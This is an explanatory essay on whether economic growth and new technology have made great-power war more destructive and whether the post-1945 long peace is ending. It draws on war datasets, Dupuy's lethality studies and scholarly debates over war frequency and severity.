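# Do economic growth and new technology make great-power war more destructive, and is the long peace ending?

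## What is the long peace, and how is the destructiveness of war measured?

The long peace is the period since 1945, in which no two great powers have fought a large direct war against each other. The American historian John Lewis Gaddis named it in 1986. A great power is one of the few states with enough military and economic strength to shape world politics, and a great-power war is one in which at least two of them fight each other directly. The two world wars were the last large ones. Since then, the leading states' economies have grown many times over and their arsenals have come to include thermonuclear missiles, so a new war between them could do far more damage. Some scholars think the long peace reflects a real change in how states behave, while others think it is a run of luck that provides little evidence about the future. They disagree partly because they define and count wars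 differently.

### Which states are great powers?

Researchers mostly take their list of great powers from the Correlates of War Project (COW), which the political scientist J. David Singer started at the University of Michigan in 1963, because no authority issues an official one. Siverson and Ward (2002) reproduce the list with its dates in *The Long Peace*. Britain, France and Russia are on it from 1816, with gaps for France during the German occupation and for Russia during its civil war. Austria-Hungary drops out in 1918 and Italy in 1943. The United States enters in 1898 and China in 1950. Germany and Japan leave in 1945 and return in 1991. For most of the Cold War, the list therefore has five great powers: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China.

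The political scientist Jack Levy compiled a longer list, from 1495 to 1975, which includes powers that later declined, such as Spain, Sweden and the Ottoman Empire. Goldstein's *Data Analysis 3* prints it with Levy's 119 wars. The two lists mostly agree after 1815, but small differences in dates can change which wars count as great-power wars. The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 counts under COW, which lists Japan from 1895, but not under Levy's list, which adds Japan in 1905.

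The Korean War complicates the idea of a long peace. American, British and French troops fought Chinese troops there between 1950 and 1953, and both lists count China as a great power by then, so by these lists a great-power war began five years into the long peace. Singer, writing in 1991, doubted that China had reached that rank before the war began, and confined the analysis to a "central system" that in practice meant the two superpowers and their European allies. Siverson and Ward object that this category has a "plastic quality", since Singer and a co-author had earlier dropped the distinction for the years after 1920. The objection seems fair. The war was also too large to leave out as minor. In Levy's data the great powers lost about 955,000 soldiers in it, which places it seventh among all the wars since 1495, just behind the Seven Years' War.

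The current peace is the longest in modern history even if it is dated from the end of the Korean War in 1953 instead of from 1945. The political scientist Charles Kegley named 1815–48 and 1871–1914 as the earlier long stretches. They lasted 33 and 43 years, and a peace that began in 1953 passed the 43-year mark in 1996. RealClearWorld's *The End of the Longest Peace?* (2025) calls the past eight decades the longest such period since the Roman Empire. That comparison rests on general history, not a count of wars, because it starts long before Levy's starting date.

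The number of wars counted also depends on the word "large" in the definition. COW has only ten wars since 1816 with major powers on both sides, and two of them are border battles between the Soviet Union and Japan, in 1938 and 1939. Levy finds 64 great-power wars in 480 years, or about thirteen a century. *Great power conflict*, a problem profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the rate over the past 500 years at only about two a century, presumably because it covers only the biggest wars. Goldstein identifies ten peaks of great-power fighting between 1495 and 1945, which is nearly the same rate.

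### What Gaddis claimed

Gaddis claimed less than the phrase "long peace" suggests. In his 1986 article, he argued that the Cold War had brought "the longest period of stability in relations among the great powers" of the twentieth century, as quoted by International Policy Digest, and that this period compared well with some of the longest in modern history. He did not call it unprecedented, and he could not have done so then, because it had lasted 41 years, two years less than the peace that ended in 1914. Kegley made that stronger claim in 1991, when the peace had lasted 46 years.

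Gaddis acknowledged in the article that the period had seen "protracted and devastating limited wars" and abundant revolutionary, ethnic and religious violence. In a passage quoted in an E-International Relations essay, Gaddis asked whether it was not stretching things to call all this peace. Gaddis wanted to explain why the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided all-out war with each other, even though they had built the largest stock of arms in history, quarrelled across most of the globe and faced provocations that might well have led to such a war in earlier times.

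Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, in *After the Hemoclysm*, call the name "long peace" "an unfortunate coinage" because readers easily take it to mean that war stopped in 1945. War more or less did stop for most Europeans, but *Wars since 1945. An Introduction* lists some of the peoples for whom it continued, including Koreans, Vietnamese, Cambodians, Afghans, Angolans, Congolese and most Arab peoples.

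Later writers have also changed which states the claim covers. Gaddis and Levy meant the two superpowers, while Kegley meant all the major powers. If the claim covers only the superpowers, dating the peace from 1945 is odd, because, as Siverson and Ward point out, the United States and Russia had not fought a war before then either. (Levy's list does include both in the Russian civil war, so this point depends on who codes the wars.) The broader claim is more interesting to anyone worried about the coming decades, because it covers China.

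### How researchers count wars and deaths

An interstate war is sustained fighting between the armed forces of two or more states. Under the COW rules, described in Sarkees's *The COW Typology of War*, it must also cause at least 1,000 battle deaths within twelve months. A state counts as a participant if it loses 100 soldiers or sends 1,000 into active combat. The requirement of sustained combat excludes massacres of prisoners and other one-sided killing.

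This is the standard data set. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, uses its 95 wars from 1823 to 2003, which range from the minimum of 1,000 battle deaths to 16,634,907 in the Second World War. Its weakness is its definition of a state. The Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership List Codebook* (2024) counts a country as a state before 1920 only if it had more than half a million people and diplomatic missions from both Britain and France. Much of the world had no such missions. Spagat and colleagues find only ten wars in the data set without a European participant between 1816 and 1913, and none in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa, although European armies were conquering both regions during that century. China appears in the data set to be at peace until 1884, decades after the Opium Wars. These omissions make the nineteenth century look more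 peaceful than it was, which distorts comparisons with the years after 1945.

Project Mars, a dataset by the political scientist Jason Lyall, partly remedies these problems. It covers 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011, each with at least 500 battlefield deaths in total, and the belligerents need not be states. It therefore includes the Napoleonic Wars, which COW omits because its data start later, and the large civil wars that armies fought in the field, but not purely guerrilla wars.

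Two sources cover the period since 1946 in more detail. The PRIO Battle Deaths data, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, estimate annual deaths in civil and interstate conflicts, including civilians killed in the fighting. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, in Sweden, records any armed conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a calendar year, so its lists include many conflicts too small for COW. Uppsala updates these lists every year, which makes them the usual source on recent trends.

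Battle deaths, the unit used here, are deaths that fighting causes directly. The long-run data sets count mostly soldiers, but they differ slightly on which ones. The *HCD codebook*, written for a data set of wars from 1816 to 1945, notes that COW includes armed personnel who died of injuries or disease resulting from the war, whereas Mars counts only those killed in battle. Spagat and colleagues treat the two measures as practically identical. That is probably safe for recent wars but less so for old ones, because until the Second World War disease killed more American soldiers than the enemy did.

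Counting civilians makes a far larger difference. Mars gives roughly 100,000 killed in action for the Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China, in which historians think tens of millions of people died. The Second World War has at least three credible death tolls. The 80,000 Hours figure of 66 million covers everyone who died. COW counts only battle deaths and gives a quarter of that, while Levy counts only the soldiers of the great powers and gives 12.9 million.

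### Four questions about war

Someone who says that war has declined may be answering any of four questions.

- **How often do wars start?** The arrival rate is the average number of new wars that begin per year. In the COW data a new interstate war begins on average every 1.91 years.
- **How many people does each war kill?** Severity is the total number of battle deaths over a whole war.
- **What share of people die?** Here one divides the deaths by a population, either the world's or that of the countries at war.
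- **How likely is a great-power war?** Such wars are a small and unusual part of the total, about one in ten of COW's interstate wars, so the general arrival rate is a poor guide to them.

Different measures of war's destructiveness can move in different directions at the same time. In an imaginary world, a war starts every two years and kills 10,000 people, an average of 5,000 deaths a year. A century later, a war starts only once every twenty years but kills 200,000. Wars are now a tenth as frequent but twenty times as deadly, so the average toll has doubled to 10,000 a year. If the population has grown fourfold over that century, the average person's risk of being killed in war has halved. An optimist and a pessimist could both cite accurate figures about this world, but none of those figures gives the chance that its two strongest states will fight.

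Severity also differs from fighting intensity, which is battle deaths per year within a war. By Levy's figures the last phase of the Thirty Years' War killed about 1.15 million of the great powers' soldiers and Korea 955,000, so the two are close in severity. But the first took thirteen years and the second three, and Korea was between three and four times as intense. (Levy and Goldstein use the word "intensity" for something else, deaths per million Europeans, which can trip up a reader who moves between the literatures.)

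None of these numbers measures destructive capacity, the damage a state could do with the resources and weapons it can bring to a war. A missile in its silo adds to capacity but kills nobody. How much of the capacity turns into deaths depends on escalation, which is growth in the intensity or scope of the fighting after a war has begun. Capacity may also make war less likely through deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the potential attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. So states can become more able to destroy each other while recorded battle deaths fall.

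### Which war was the worst?

The choice of denominator matters as much as the choice of question. The figures below illustrate this with the Second World War, the Mongol conquests of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, and the Paraguayan War of 1864–70, in which Paraguay fought Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay together. They include civilians. The figures for the two older wars are common estimates with wide margins of error. The Mongol toll in particular relies on Chinese population registers, which stopped counting people who fled as well as people who died.

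| War | Deaths | Share of world population | Share of all warring populations | Share of the losing side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 66 million | about 3% | 3–4% | about 5% |
| Mongol conquests | about 40 million | about 10% | 20–25% | 20–25% |
| Paraguayan War | about 0.3 million | about 0.02% | 2–3% | from under 20% to over 60% |

The Second World War killed more people than any other war. The Mongol conquests killed three times as large a share of the world's population, which was perhaps 400 million in 1200 and some 2.3 billion in 1940. The Paraguayan War was very small by either measure.

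Dividing deaths by the populations of the countries at war raises the Paraguayan War's figure a hundredfold, almost to that of the Second World War. It still ranks last of the three wars because Brazil, with roughly ten million people, accounts for most of the combined population. Paraguay had fewer than a million people, and historians' estimates of the share it lost range from under a fifth to more than three-fifths. If the higher estimates are right, this was by far the worst of the three wars for the people of the defeated country.

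Each denominator implies a different group at risk. *Is War Less Deadly?* explains that dividing war deaths by world population treats death in war like death from heart disease, as a risk to everyone. Dividing by the population of the warring countries treats people as at risk only once governments choose to fight, and dividing by the number of soldiers limits the risk to those in uniform. Researchers still disagree about whether to divide at all. The choice between the two population denominators matters less for the very largest wars, because the countries at war then contain most of humanity. The two population shares are nearly equal in the row for the Second World War.

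## How do economic growth and invention add to the power to destroy?

A state's destructive capacity is the product of three factors:

**destructive capacity = output × share of output given to war × destruction per unit spent**

Output is what the economy produces in a year, and the share is the part of it the government can devote to a war. Destruction per unit spent is the damage a given sum buys. It depends mostly on technology, but also on skill. The American military historian Trevor Dupuy estimated that 100 German soldiers in the world wars were as effective in combat as about 120 Western Allied soldiers in similarly equipped units.

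Because the three factors multiply, moderate changes in each can change capacity greatly. If all three double, capacity rises eightfold. If output grows by 3% a year, the damage a dollar can buy grows by 2% and the share stays the same, capacity grows by about 5% a year and doubles every fourteen years. Nobody can measure damage per dollar exactly, since the same bomb does far more damage in a wooden city than in a desert. The formula therefore helps separate the causes but cannot give a precise estimate.

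### How much of an economy can go to war?

For most of history, rulers could collect only a small part of what their subjects produced. In *The Frequency of Wars*, the economic historians Harrison and Wolf (2011) cite estimates that no sixteenth-century ruler collected more than 5% of national product in central revenues. A medieval king who wanted an army had to ask the nobles for armed men or taxes, and needed their consent either way. Lenders were also wary, because a king's debts were personal and might lapse when he died.

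This changed first in north-western Europe. In the seventeenth century, Dutch and English state revenues rose to 10% and then 20% of national income. In England, the Civil War and the revolution of 1688 put new limits on the crown, which made default less likely and lending to the state more attractive. Borrowing lets a government at war spend far more in a year than it can collect in tax and repay the debt over later decades.

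By the twentieth century, governments could tax incomes, sell bonds to millions of savers, conscript most young men and direct factories to make arms. The table gives economic historians' estimates of government spending during the two world wars. The First World War figures cover all government spending, including civilian services, so they somewhat overstate the military share. The Second World War figures cover only military spending.

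| Country | First World War: 1913 and peak | Second World War: 1939 and peak |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 8%, 64% (1916) | 15%, 55% (1943) |
| France | 10%, 54% (1918) | – |
| Germany | 10%, 59% (1917) | 23%, 70% (1943) |
| United States | 2%, 17% (1918) | 1%, 42% (1943–44) |
| Soviet Union | – | 17% (1940), 61% (1942–43) |
| Japan | – | 22%, 76% (1944) |
| Italy | – | 8%, 23% (1941) |

The main combatants in both world wars spent more than half their national income on the war effort at some point. They had never done so before 1914 and have not done so since 1945. Before 1914, too many people had to work in the fields to keep everyone fed, and governments lacked the officials to manage a larger war effort. After 1945, a rich or large country could buy devastating force in the form of nuclear weapons for a few billion dollars, so it no longer needed to devote half its economy to war.

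Richer countries can usually spare a larger share of their output for war, so output and share are less independent than the formula implies. In the First World War, the Ottoman government controlled at most a fifth of national output, and Austria-Hungary spent at most a third on its forces. Food was a large part of the problem. When Russian and Austrian factories switched to arms, peasants could no longer buy cloth and metal goods with the money from their grain, so they kept the grain, and towns went hungry even though there was still enough food in the country. Britain imported most of its calories but, as Harrison and Wolf note, fed its people without much difficulty through both wars. The main exception is the Soviet Union, which was poor but used coercion, rationing, central planning and Allied aid to mobilise as fully as much richer states.

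Conscription also took a larger share of men in rich countries. Across nineteen countries and colonial territories in the First World War, the share of men aged 15 to 49 who served was about seven percentage points higher for each extra $1,000 of income per head (in 1990 prices), after allowing for distance from the front and time spent in the war. About 70 million people served in that war and about 110 million in the Second World War.

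Mass production supplied the armed forces of the Second World War with large numbers of weapons. American factories built about 25,000 combat aircraft in 1942 and 74,000 in 1944. Between 1942 and 1944, the main Allies built 184,000 tanks and self-propelled guns, while the Axis powers built 40,000. In the First World War, all the armies combined had received about 9,000 tanks.

In 1944, the United States produced about $1.5 trillion in 1990 prices and spent 42% of it, or some $630 billion, on the war. An economy ten times larger could spend $6.3 trillion a year at the same share, or match American war spending in 1944 with only 4.2% of its output, which is closer to a peacetime defence budget than to a war economy. The American economy is now roughly nine times its 1944 size.

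The sum probably overstates what growth adds. Much of the extra output in a modern economy is services, and a hospital or a bank cannot switch to making shells as a car factory can. Conversion also takes time. Even in the 1940s, American aircraft production took two years to triple, so a war that lasted only weeks would be fought mainly with weapons already in store. Growth in the decades before such a war would matter only to the extent that governments had spent the extra output on arms.

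### From fertiliser, flight and physics to weapons

Invention mainly affects the last factor, which is how much destruction a given sum of money buys. The weapons of the two world wars drew heavily on civilian industry and pure science.

**Nitrogen fixation.** Air is mostly nitrogen, but crops and explosives factories can use it only in compounds such as ammonia or nitrates. Before 1914, Europe imported most of its nitrates from natural deposits in Chile. In 1909, the German chemist Fritz Haber made ammonia by passing nitrogen and hydrogen over a catalyst at high pressure. Carl Bosch, an engineer at the chemical company BASF, scaled the process up, and the first plant opened in 1913 to make fertiliser.

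A year later, the British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate. BASF added a step that oxidised the ammonia to make nitric acid, the starting material for TNT and most other explosives of the time. Without synthetic nitrogen, Germany might well have run short of shells within a year or two, because it would have had the money and factories to make them but too little explosive to fill them. The process therefore helped to prolong the war, though it did not make any shell deadlier. The army's demand also left less nitrogen for German farms, whose harvests fell. Today, fertiliser from the same process helps to grow food for roughly half of humanity.

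**Aviation.** The Wright brothers made their first powered flight in 1903. Eight years later, an Italian pilot in Libya dropped small bombs by hand on Ottoman positions. German airships and bombers killed about 1,400 people in Britain during the First World War. The raids frightened the public but did little damage by the standards of that war.

Between the wars, airlines and air mail helped pay for metal airframes, stronger engines and radio navigation, all of which bombers also needed. The German Heinkel 111 bomber first appeared in public as an airliner. By 1943, a British Lancaster could carry about six tonnes of bombs. On one night in March 1945, some 280 American bombers burned about forty square kilometres of Tokyo and killed perhaps 80,000 to 100,000 people. Economic output mattered as much as invention, because destroying a city this way took hundreds of aircraft. The Allies had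 built nearly 300,000 combat aircraft in the three years to 1944.

**Nuclear physics.** In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. Each split releases energy and two or three neutrons, which can split more nuclei. If every split causes two more, the number of splits doubles with each step, and about eighty doublings would split all the atoms in a kilogram of uranium. This takes less than a millionth of a second and releases about as much energy as 17,000 tons of TNT. The United States dropped the first bombs on Japan less than seven years after the discovery. The project that built them cost about $2 billion, under 1% of what the country spent on the war.

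The atomic bomb, Harrison and Wolf's example of cheap destruction, let one plane do what had taken fleets of bombers years, but it did not yet save money in 1945. American analysts estimated after the war that 220 B-29 bombers with ordinary bombs could have done the same damage as the atomic bomb did at Hiroshima. Those bombers would have cost around $130 million, and most could have flown again. The atomic project had produced three bombs by mid-August 1945, including the one tested in New Mexico, at an average of well over $600 million each. The large savings came once the plants existed, when each further bomb cost only a small fraction of that. By 1954, the United States had tested a thermonuclear bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima.

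### Do useful technologies usually become weapons?

People often take these histories as evidence that a technology that helps people release energy, move goods or send messages will also help them fight, and that rival states will adapt it for war because they fear others will do so first. Many other cases fit this pattern. Railways carried conscripts to the front, the barbed wire that ranchers used also protected trenches, and early tanks ran on tracks adapted from farm tractors.

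Most inventions have at most a slight effect on how much damage a state can do for the same money. People who claim that inventions generally add to the power to destroy tend to start from weapons and trace them back to civilian inventions. A fairer test would list all the inventions of a decade and count how many made destruction cheaper. The years from 1900 to 1910 produced the aeroplane and synthetic ammonia, but also air conditioning, the powered vacuum cleaner and the tea bag. Armies use air conditioning too, but if every military use counted, the claim would be true of almost everything and would explain very little. A few inventions do have an enormous effect, so the claim can be worrying even if it doesn't hold for most of them.

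Some inventions have mainly helped defenders. Radar let a fairly small British fighter force intercept German bombers in 1940, although by 1943 British bombers carried radar to find German cities. Vaccines and antiseptic surgery saved many soldiers' lives, but healthier armies could stay in the field longer.

Technology that favours the defence does not necessarily save lives. In the mid-nineteenth century, armies adopted the conoidal bullet, a pointed bullet for rifled muskets, which raised infantry's effective range from under 200 metres to over 1,000. This helped defenders so much that attackers won only 49% of the battles from 1860 to 1899 in Dupuy's collection, compared with 77% of those from the seventeenth century. Casualty rates still doubled. Inventions that are not weapons can also make war deadlier. Dupuy gave the field telephone most of the credit for the return of artillery as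 the biggest killer in the world wars. It let gunners fire from behind a hill while an observer farther forward told them where their shells were landing.

### Has cheaper destruction made conflict more common?

If arms have become cheaper and states can raise more money, governments may also resort to force more often. Harrison and Wolf argue that this has happened. They counted the pairs of countries that had a militarised dispute in each year from 1870 to 2001, using a Correlates of War data set that includes shows of force, such as sending ships or closing a border, as well as actual fighting. The number rose by about 2% a year. (The trend falls to about 1% a year, though it remains clear, after allowing for the tendency of conflict in one year to carry over into the next.)

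Much of the rise comes from growth in the number of states, from roughly 47 in 1870 to roughly 187 in 2001. Because *n* states form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, the number of pairs that could quarrel rose from about 1,100 to about 17,400. The chance that any one pair had a dispute was lower at the end of the period than in the 1870s. Harrison and Wolf do not think this makes the trend harmless, because the new states were partly a product of war and nationalism, and each of them could decide to fight its neighbours.

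Harrison and Wolf argue more broadly that scholars of war have studied why governments want to fight and neglected what enables them to. In their view, economic and political progress has made war easier. Destructive power has become cheaper, and its price has fallen even relative to civilian goods, according to a University of Warwick summary of the research. Democracies can tax and borrow more. A country that falls out with a neighbour also loses less, because global trade lets it keep trading with more distant partners. They conclude that states may therefore fight more often "because we can".

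This part of the paper is historical narrative and includes no statistical test of whether cheaper arms caused more disputes. One of the paper's own results counts somewhat against the idea. Countries with larger economies started more than their share of disputes, but countries with higher incomes per head did not, although they could presumably afford more destruction per citizen.

The political scientists Gleditsch and Pickering (2014), in *Wars are becoming less frequent*, objected first that most of these disputes were nothing like wars. Only 313 of the 1,553 disputes that the data set codes as a "use of force" have any recorded deaths. One of the 1,553 is a three-day dispute in 1997 in which Canada seized four American fishing boats and released them after their captains paid a fine. The method also weights events oddly. The data set counts each world war as one dispute, but counts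 the quarrels over the Spratly Islands, a few square kilometres of land in the South China Sea, as twelve. Gleditsch and Pickering suspect that small incidents from the nineteenth century are missing because fewer sources recorded them.

When they counted only interstate wars, they found no increase. A straight line through the data from the early nineteenth century to 2010 slopes slightly downwards, but the slope is not statistically significant. A curve fits better. It peaks in the later nineteenth century, has a smaller peak around the 1960s and falls to a very low level after the Cold War.

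Harrison and Wolf (2012) replied in a second article, *The Frequency of Wars*. They conceded that "conflict" or "dispute" would have been more precise than "war", but defended the trend itself. More than half of the "use of force" disputes involved military action by both sides, and some of the apparently bloodless ones were serious, such as the German occupation of Czechoslovakia. They also pointed out that they counted pairs of countries, so the Second World War adds about 155 conflicts to their total rather than one. The upward trend in the more serious disputes remains when the years before 1914 are left out.

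Gleditsch and Pickering seem right that the data do not show wars becoming more frequent, though the increase in disputes may be at least partly real. Their objection to the economic argument matters more for great powers. A government decides whether to fight partly by its chance of winning, which depends on how strong it is relative to its opponent. If arms become cheaper for both sides, their relative strength need not change, and a more destructive war gives both a stronger reason to settle. Harrison and Wolf replied that they had never claimed a simple link between the price of arms and the risk of war, and that more destructive weapons can also make a balance less stable, for example by rewarding whoever strikes first.

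Neither side disputes that destruction has become cheaper, but they disagree over whether this makes fighting more likely. Their data cover mostly small clashes between all kinds of states, so they provide little evidence about whether it does so among great powers.

### Deadlier weapons and emptier battlefields

Dupuy found that soldiers did not die in battle at a much higher rate even though weapons had become much more destructive. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (2017), the work began in 1964 with a study for the US Army, which wanted to know how major advances in weapons since Roman times had changed tactics. Dupuy drew on 58 case studies by 21 authors and refined the results in books published in 1979 and 1980.

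Dupuy's theoretical lethality index estimates how many people a weapon could put out of action in an hour if they stood close together in the open. It combines the weapon's rate of fire, range, accuracy and reliability with the number of people one shot can hit and how badly it would injure them. The figures below add up the index values for the weapons of a typical army of 100,000. The last column divides that total by the area the army occupied.

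| Period | Lethality of the army (antiquity = 1) | Area occupied, km² | Lethality per m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antiquity | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Napoleonic Wars | 2.8 | 20 | 0.27 |
| American Civil War | 7.2 | 26 | 0.55 |
| First World War | 117 | 250 | 0.94 |
| Second World War | 641 | 2,750 | 0.47 |
| Arab-Israeli War of 1973 | 825 | 3,500 | 0.47 |

Armies reacted to deadlier weapons by spreading out. A soldier in an ancient army had about ten square metres, and one in 1973 had about 35,000. Over that time, an army's weapons became 825 times as lethal, but its soldiers spread over 3,500 times as much ground, so each square metre held less than a quarter as much potential killing power. The Dupuy Institute's *Dispersion versus Lethality* says this reaction "outweighed the increase" in firepower.

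Daily casualty rates, the share of a force killed or wounded in a day of battle, fell over the same centuries. Around 1630, the winning side typically lost about 15% of its men in a day and the losing side about 30%. By the late 1840s, these figures had halved. The decline was interrupted by temporary rises under Napoleon and after the conoidal bullet arrived. The Dupuy Institute puts losses in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war close to those in intensive battles of the Second World War, and losses in both wars below those in the First World War.

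Dispersion cannot fully explain why casualty rates fell. By Dupuy's account they fell over the long run, even though lethality per square metre more than tripled between Napoleon's time and the First World War. Soldiers had also learned to take cover, first by lying down and later in trenches, but the index measures lethality against soldiers standing in the open.

The finding is also limited to daily casualty rates, which leave out how many days armies fight and how many soldiers they send. An army of 100,000 that loses 15% of its men in a one-day battle, and does not fight again that year, suffers 15,000 casualties. One that loses 0.5% a day for 100 days, with replacements keeping it at full strength, suffers 50,000. Railways, lorries, canned food and conscription made longer fighting possible. The Second World War could have lower daily rates than the First and still cause about twice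 as many battle deaths because it lasted 40% longer and involved far more soldiers.

A city also can't spread out as an army can. Governments can evacuate children and dig shelters, but houses, factories and most workers have to stay where they are. Dupuy's results are good evidence that deadlier weapons need not kill a larger share of soldiers on a battlefield. They are much weaker evidence about bombing, and weaker still about nuclear war.

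### Capacity that states do not use

Governments also choose which weapons to use and what to aim at, so they rarely do all the damage they could. Precision weapons have widened the gap between possible and actual damage. By a common American estimate, hitting a single building with high confidence took about 9,000 bombs in the Second World War and one or two guided bombs by 1991. An attacker who wants to destroy a particular bridge or headquarters can now do so for far less money, and may kill fewer people nearby. But an attacker can also use this accuracy against power stations and water works, and a government that expects few deaths may be readier to start bombing.

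War aims matter at least as much. In the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States all held large stocks of poison gas, but none used them on the battlefield, partly for fear of retaliation. In Korea, the American government wanted to save the South without starting a wider war. It had hundreds of atomic bombs but used none, kept its bombing south of the Chinese border, and spent at most about 14% of national output on defence, a third of the share it spent in 1944. Even so, the war killed nearly a million of the great powers' soldiers.

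## Have great-power wars become rarer but worse?

If states can do more damage and have more reason to hold back, they may fight each other less often but lose more people each time. Many scholars of war think great-power wars have followed this pattern since about 1500. The records support the fall in frequency well, but whether the wars became deadlier depends on what one counts and how one treats the two world wars.

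The main evidence comes from *War in the modern great power system* (Levy, 2014), first published in 1983. Levy identified great powers by their military strength, their ability to use it beyond their borders and their standing with other states, then listed the wars they fought from 1495 to 1975, leaving out colonial wars. To exclude long conflicts with little fighting, *Great Power Wars, 1495-1815* (Levy, 1994) required an average of 1,000 battle deaths a year. For each war, Levy recorded how long it lasted, how many great powers took part, how many of their soldiers died, and how many died for each year that a great power spent fighting.

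Levy found that wars between great powers had become rarer but more serious in every respect except duration. The table groups the 64 great-power wars on the list by start date and counts only deaths among the great powers' own soldiers.

| Wars that began in | Number | Average deaths per war | Median deaths per war | Deaths per year | Deaths per year per million Europeans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
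| 1495–1599 | 27 | 33,000 | 24,000 | 8,000 | 110 |
| 1600–99 | 17 | 225,000 | 108,000 | 38,000 | 420 |
| 1700–99 | 10 | 349,000 | 76,000 | 35,000 | 330 |
| 1800–99 | 5 | 464,000 | 180,000 | 23,000 | 200 |
| 1900–75 | 5 | 4.3 million | 955,000 | 285,000 | 2,100 |
| 1900–75 without the world wars | 3 | 325,000 | 16,000 | 13,000 | 90 |

Great powers fought each other almost constantly in the sixteenth century. Goldstein finds only three years without a great-power war between 1511 and 1606. Great powers fought each other in only eight years between 1816 and 1913. War between them became rarer even though there were more great powers. Levy lists four in 1530 and eight in 1910, so the number of pairs that could have fought rose from 6 to 28.

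### How much depends on the world wars?

The two world wars account for almost two-thirds of all the deaths in the table. Without them, the average great-power war killed fewer soldiers in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth, but that comparison is hardly fair because it still includes the Napoleonic Wars, which dominate the nineteenth century in the same way. The other four wars of that century killed an average of just 113,000 soldiers.

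The median death toll, which one enormous war cannot distort, also rises over the five centuries. But the median is unreliable with only five wars, as in 1900–75, when it is just the death toll of the Korean War.

The rise was also uneven. Average deaths grew sevenfold between the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, only doubled over the next two, and then jumped in 1914. Goldstein's figures for fighting intensity show a similar plateau. The last phase of the Thirty Years' War killed about 88,000 of the great powers' soldiers a year and the Napoleonic Wars about 156,000. The First World War killed 1.9 million a year and the Second 2.2 million. By 1913, great-power wars had clearly become rarer, but there was much less evidence that they were still getting worse.

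### Why might wars become rarer as they get worse?

Levy and another political scientist, William Thompson, later argued in *The Arc of War* (2011) that warfare grew over ten millennia in three main spurts (summarised in Levy and Thompson 2012). The first began in Mesopotamia in the late fourth millennium BCE, the second came in China and around the eastern Mediterranean after about 500 BCE, and the third ran in Europe from about 1500 to 1945. In each, changes in the economy, government, armies, weapons and outside threats drove one another. A European ruler with a dangerous neighbour raised a larger army, which required more taxes and a stronger central government. The neighbour then felt threatened and did the same.

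Levy and Thompson argue that industrialization eventually made war between advanced states so expensive to prepare for and fight that these states became less likely to start one. Wars became worse because states grew more capable, and rarer because governments could see how bad the next one would be. The argument does not cover wars between industrial and mainly agrarian states. Levy and Thompson expect strong states to keep intervening in weak ones, where it costs them less.

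This may well explain something about the years since 1945, but it fits the earlier decline poorly. The number of great-power wars had already fallen from 27 to 10 a century before anyone fought an industrial war. Nor did the cost of the First World War prevent a second one 21 years later. Levy's own 1983 study found no evidence that fighting a war made states more averse to the next. (That isn't quite a contradiction, since a government may forget the last war and still fear the weapons of the next.)

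In *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 1* (Russett, Ferguson and colleagues, 2013), the historians Stephen Morillo and Clifford Rogers also doubted that the book's data could support such broad generalisations, while the anthropologist Brian Ferguson thought the archaeological material was about as good as one could hope for. Such doubts matter less for Europe in the last five centuries, where the records are much better than for Bronze Age Mesopotamia.

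### Did the French Revolution make wars larger?

Cederman, Warren and Sornette (2011) argue in *Testing Clausewitz* that the main change came before industrial warfare and had a political cause. Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general who fought against Napoleon, later wrote that war had become "the business of the people". Under the old monarchies, subjects owed obedience to a ruler, who fought with professional soldiers. After 1789, the French government claimed to speak for the nation, and in 1793 it called up young men in vast numbers. Over the following century, other governments also learned to win their citizens' loyalty through political rights, schools and national symbols, and could then ask far more of them in war.

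To test this, Cederman and colleagues extended Levy's list to 1997, which gave them 118 wars with a great power on at least one side. They measured how quickly wars become rarer as they get larger, rather than comparing averages, which a few huge wars would dominate. Wars with at least 10,000 deaths fit a power law, in which multiplying the size by a fixed factor always divides the frequency by a fixed factor. Their estimates imply that about one in twenty wars that reached 10,000 deaths would go on to reach a million before 1789, compared with one in five afterwards. If nothing had changed, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 0.5% of the time.

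In case 1789 was an arbitrary choice, they then compared the wars in the 75 years before each possible date with those in the 75 years after it. Only dates between 1780 and 1790 passed the usual 5% test for statistical significance.

Only 19 wars on their list after 1789 reached 10,000 deaths, so the world wars strongly affect this result too. If the calculation leaves them out, about one in seven later wars would reach a million deaths, and the difference from the earlier period narrowly misses the 5% significance threshold. A change in who is counted explains little of the increase. The figures before 1815 cover only the great powers' soldiers, whereas most later ones cover all sides, but using Levy's narrower figures for the later wars up to 1975 gives almost the same result.

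It is less clear that politics mattered more than technology. Cederman and colleagues found the same shift after dividing the deaths by world population, which is good evidence that population growth did not cause it. They found it again after dividing by world output per person to allow for economic and technological progress. But this second adjustment does very little to remove the effect of better weapons. Output per person only about tripled between 1820 and 1940, while on Dupuy's index the weapons of a typical army became more than 200 times as lethal between the Napoleonic Wars and the Second World War.

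Napoleon's muskets and cannon were not very different from those of the Seven Years' War, so new weapons can hardly explain why the wars of 1792–1815 were so large. Nationalism fits the timing better. By the time of the world wars, both causes were at work. Nationalism let governments commit a larger share of their people and wealth to war, and industry supplied the railways, rifles and shells that made armies of millions possible. But nationalism cannot explain the sevenfold rise in average deaths between the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Better tax collection and larger standing armies are more likely causes.

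Cederman and colleagues also propose that each soldier one state calls up alarms the citizens of its rival, which makes it easier for the rival to recruit the next one. In their model, the growth of each army depends on the share of people already mobilised on both sides, raised to powers *b* and *c*. If *b* + *c* is greater than 1, mobilisation keeps accelerating. If war can break out at any moment during the build-up, and deaths are proportional to the number of soldiers mobilised by then, the sizes of wars follow a power law.

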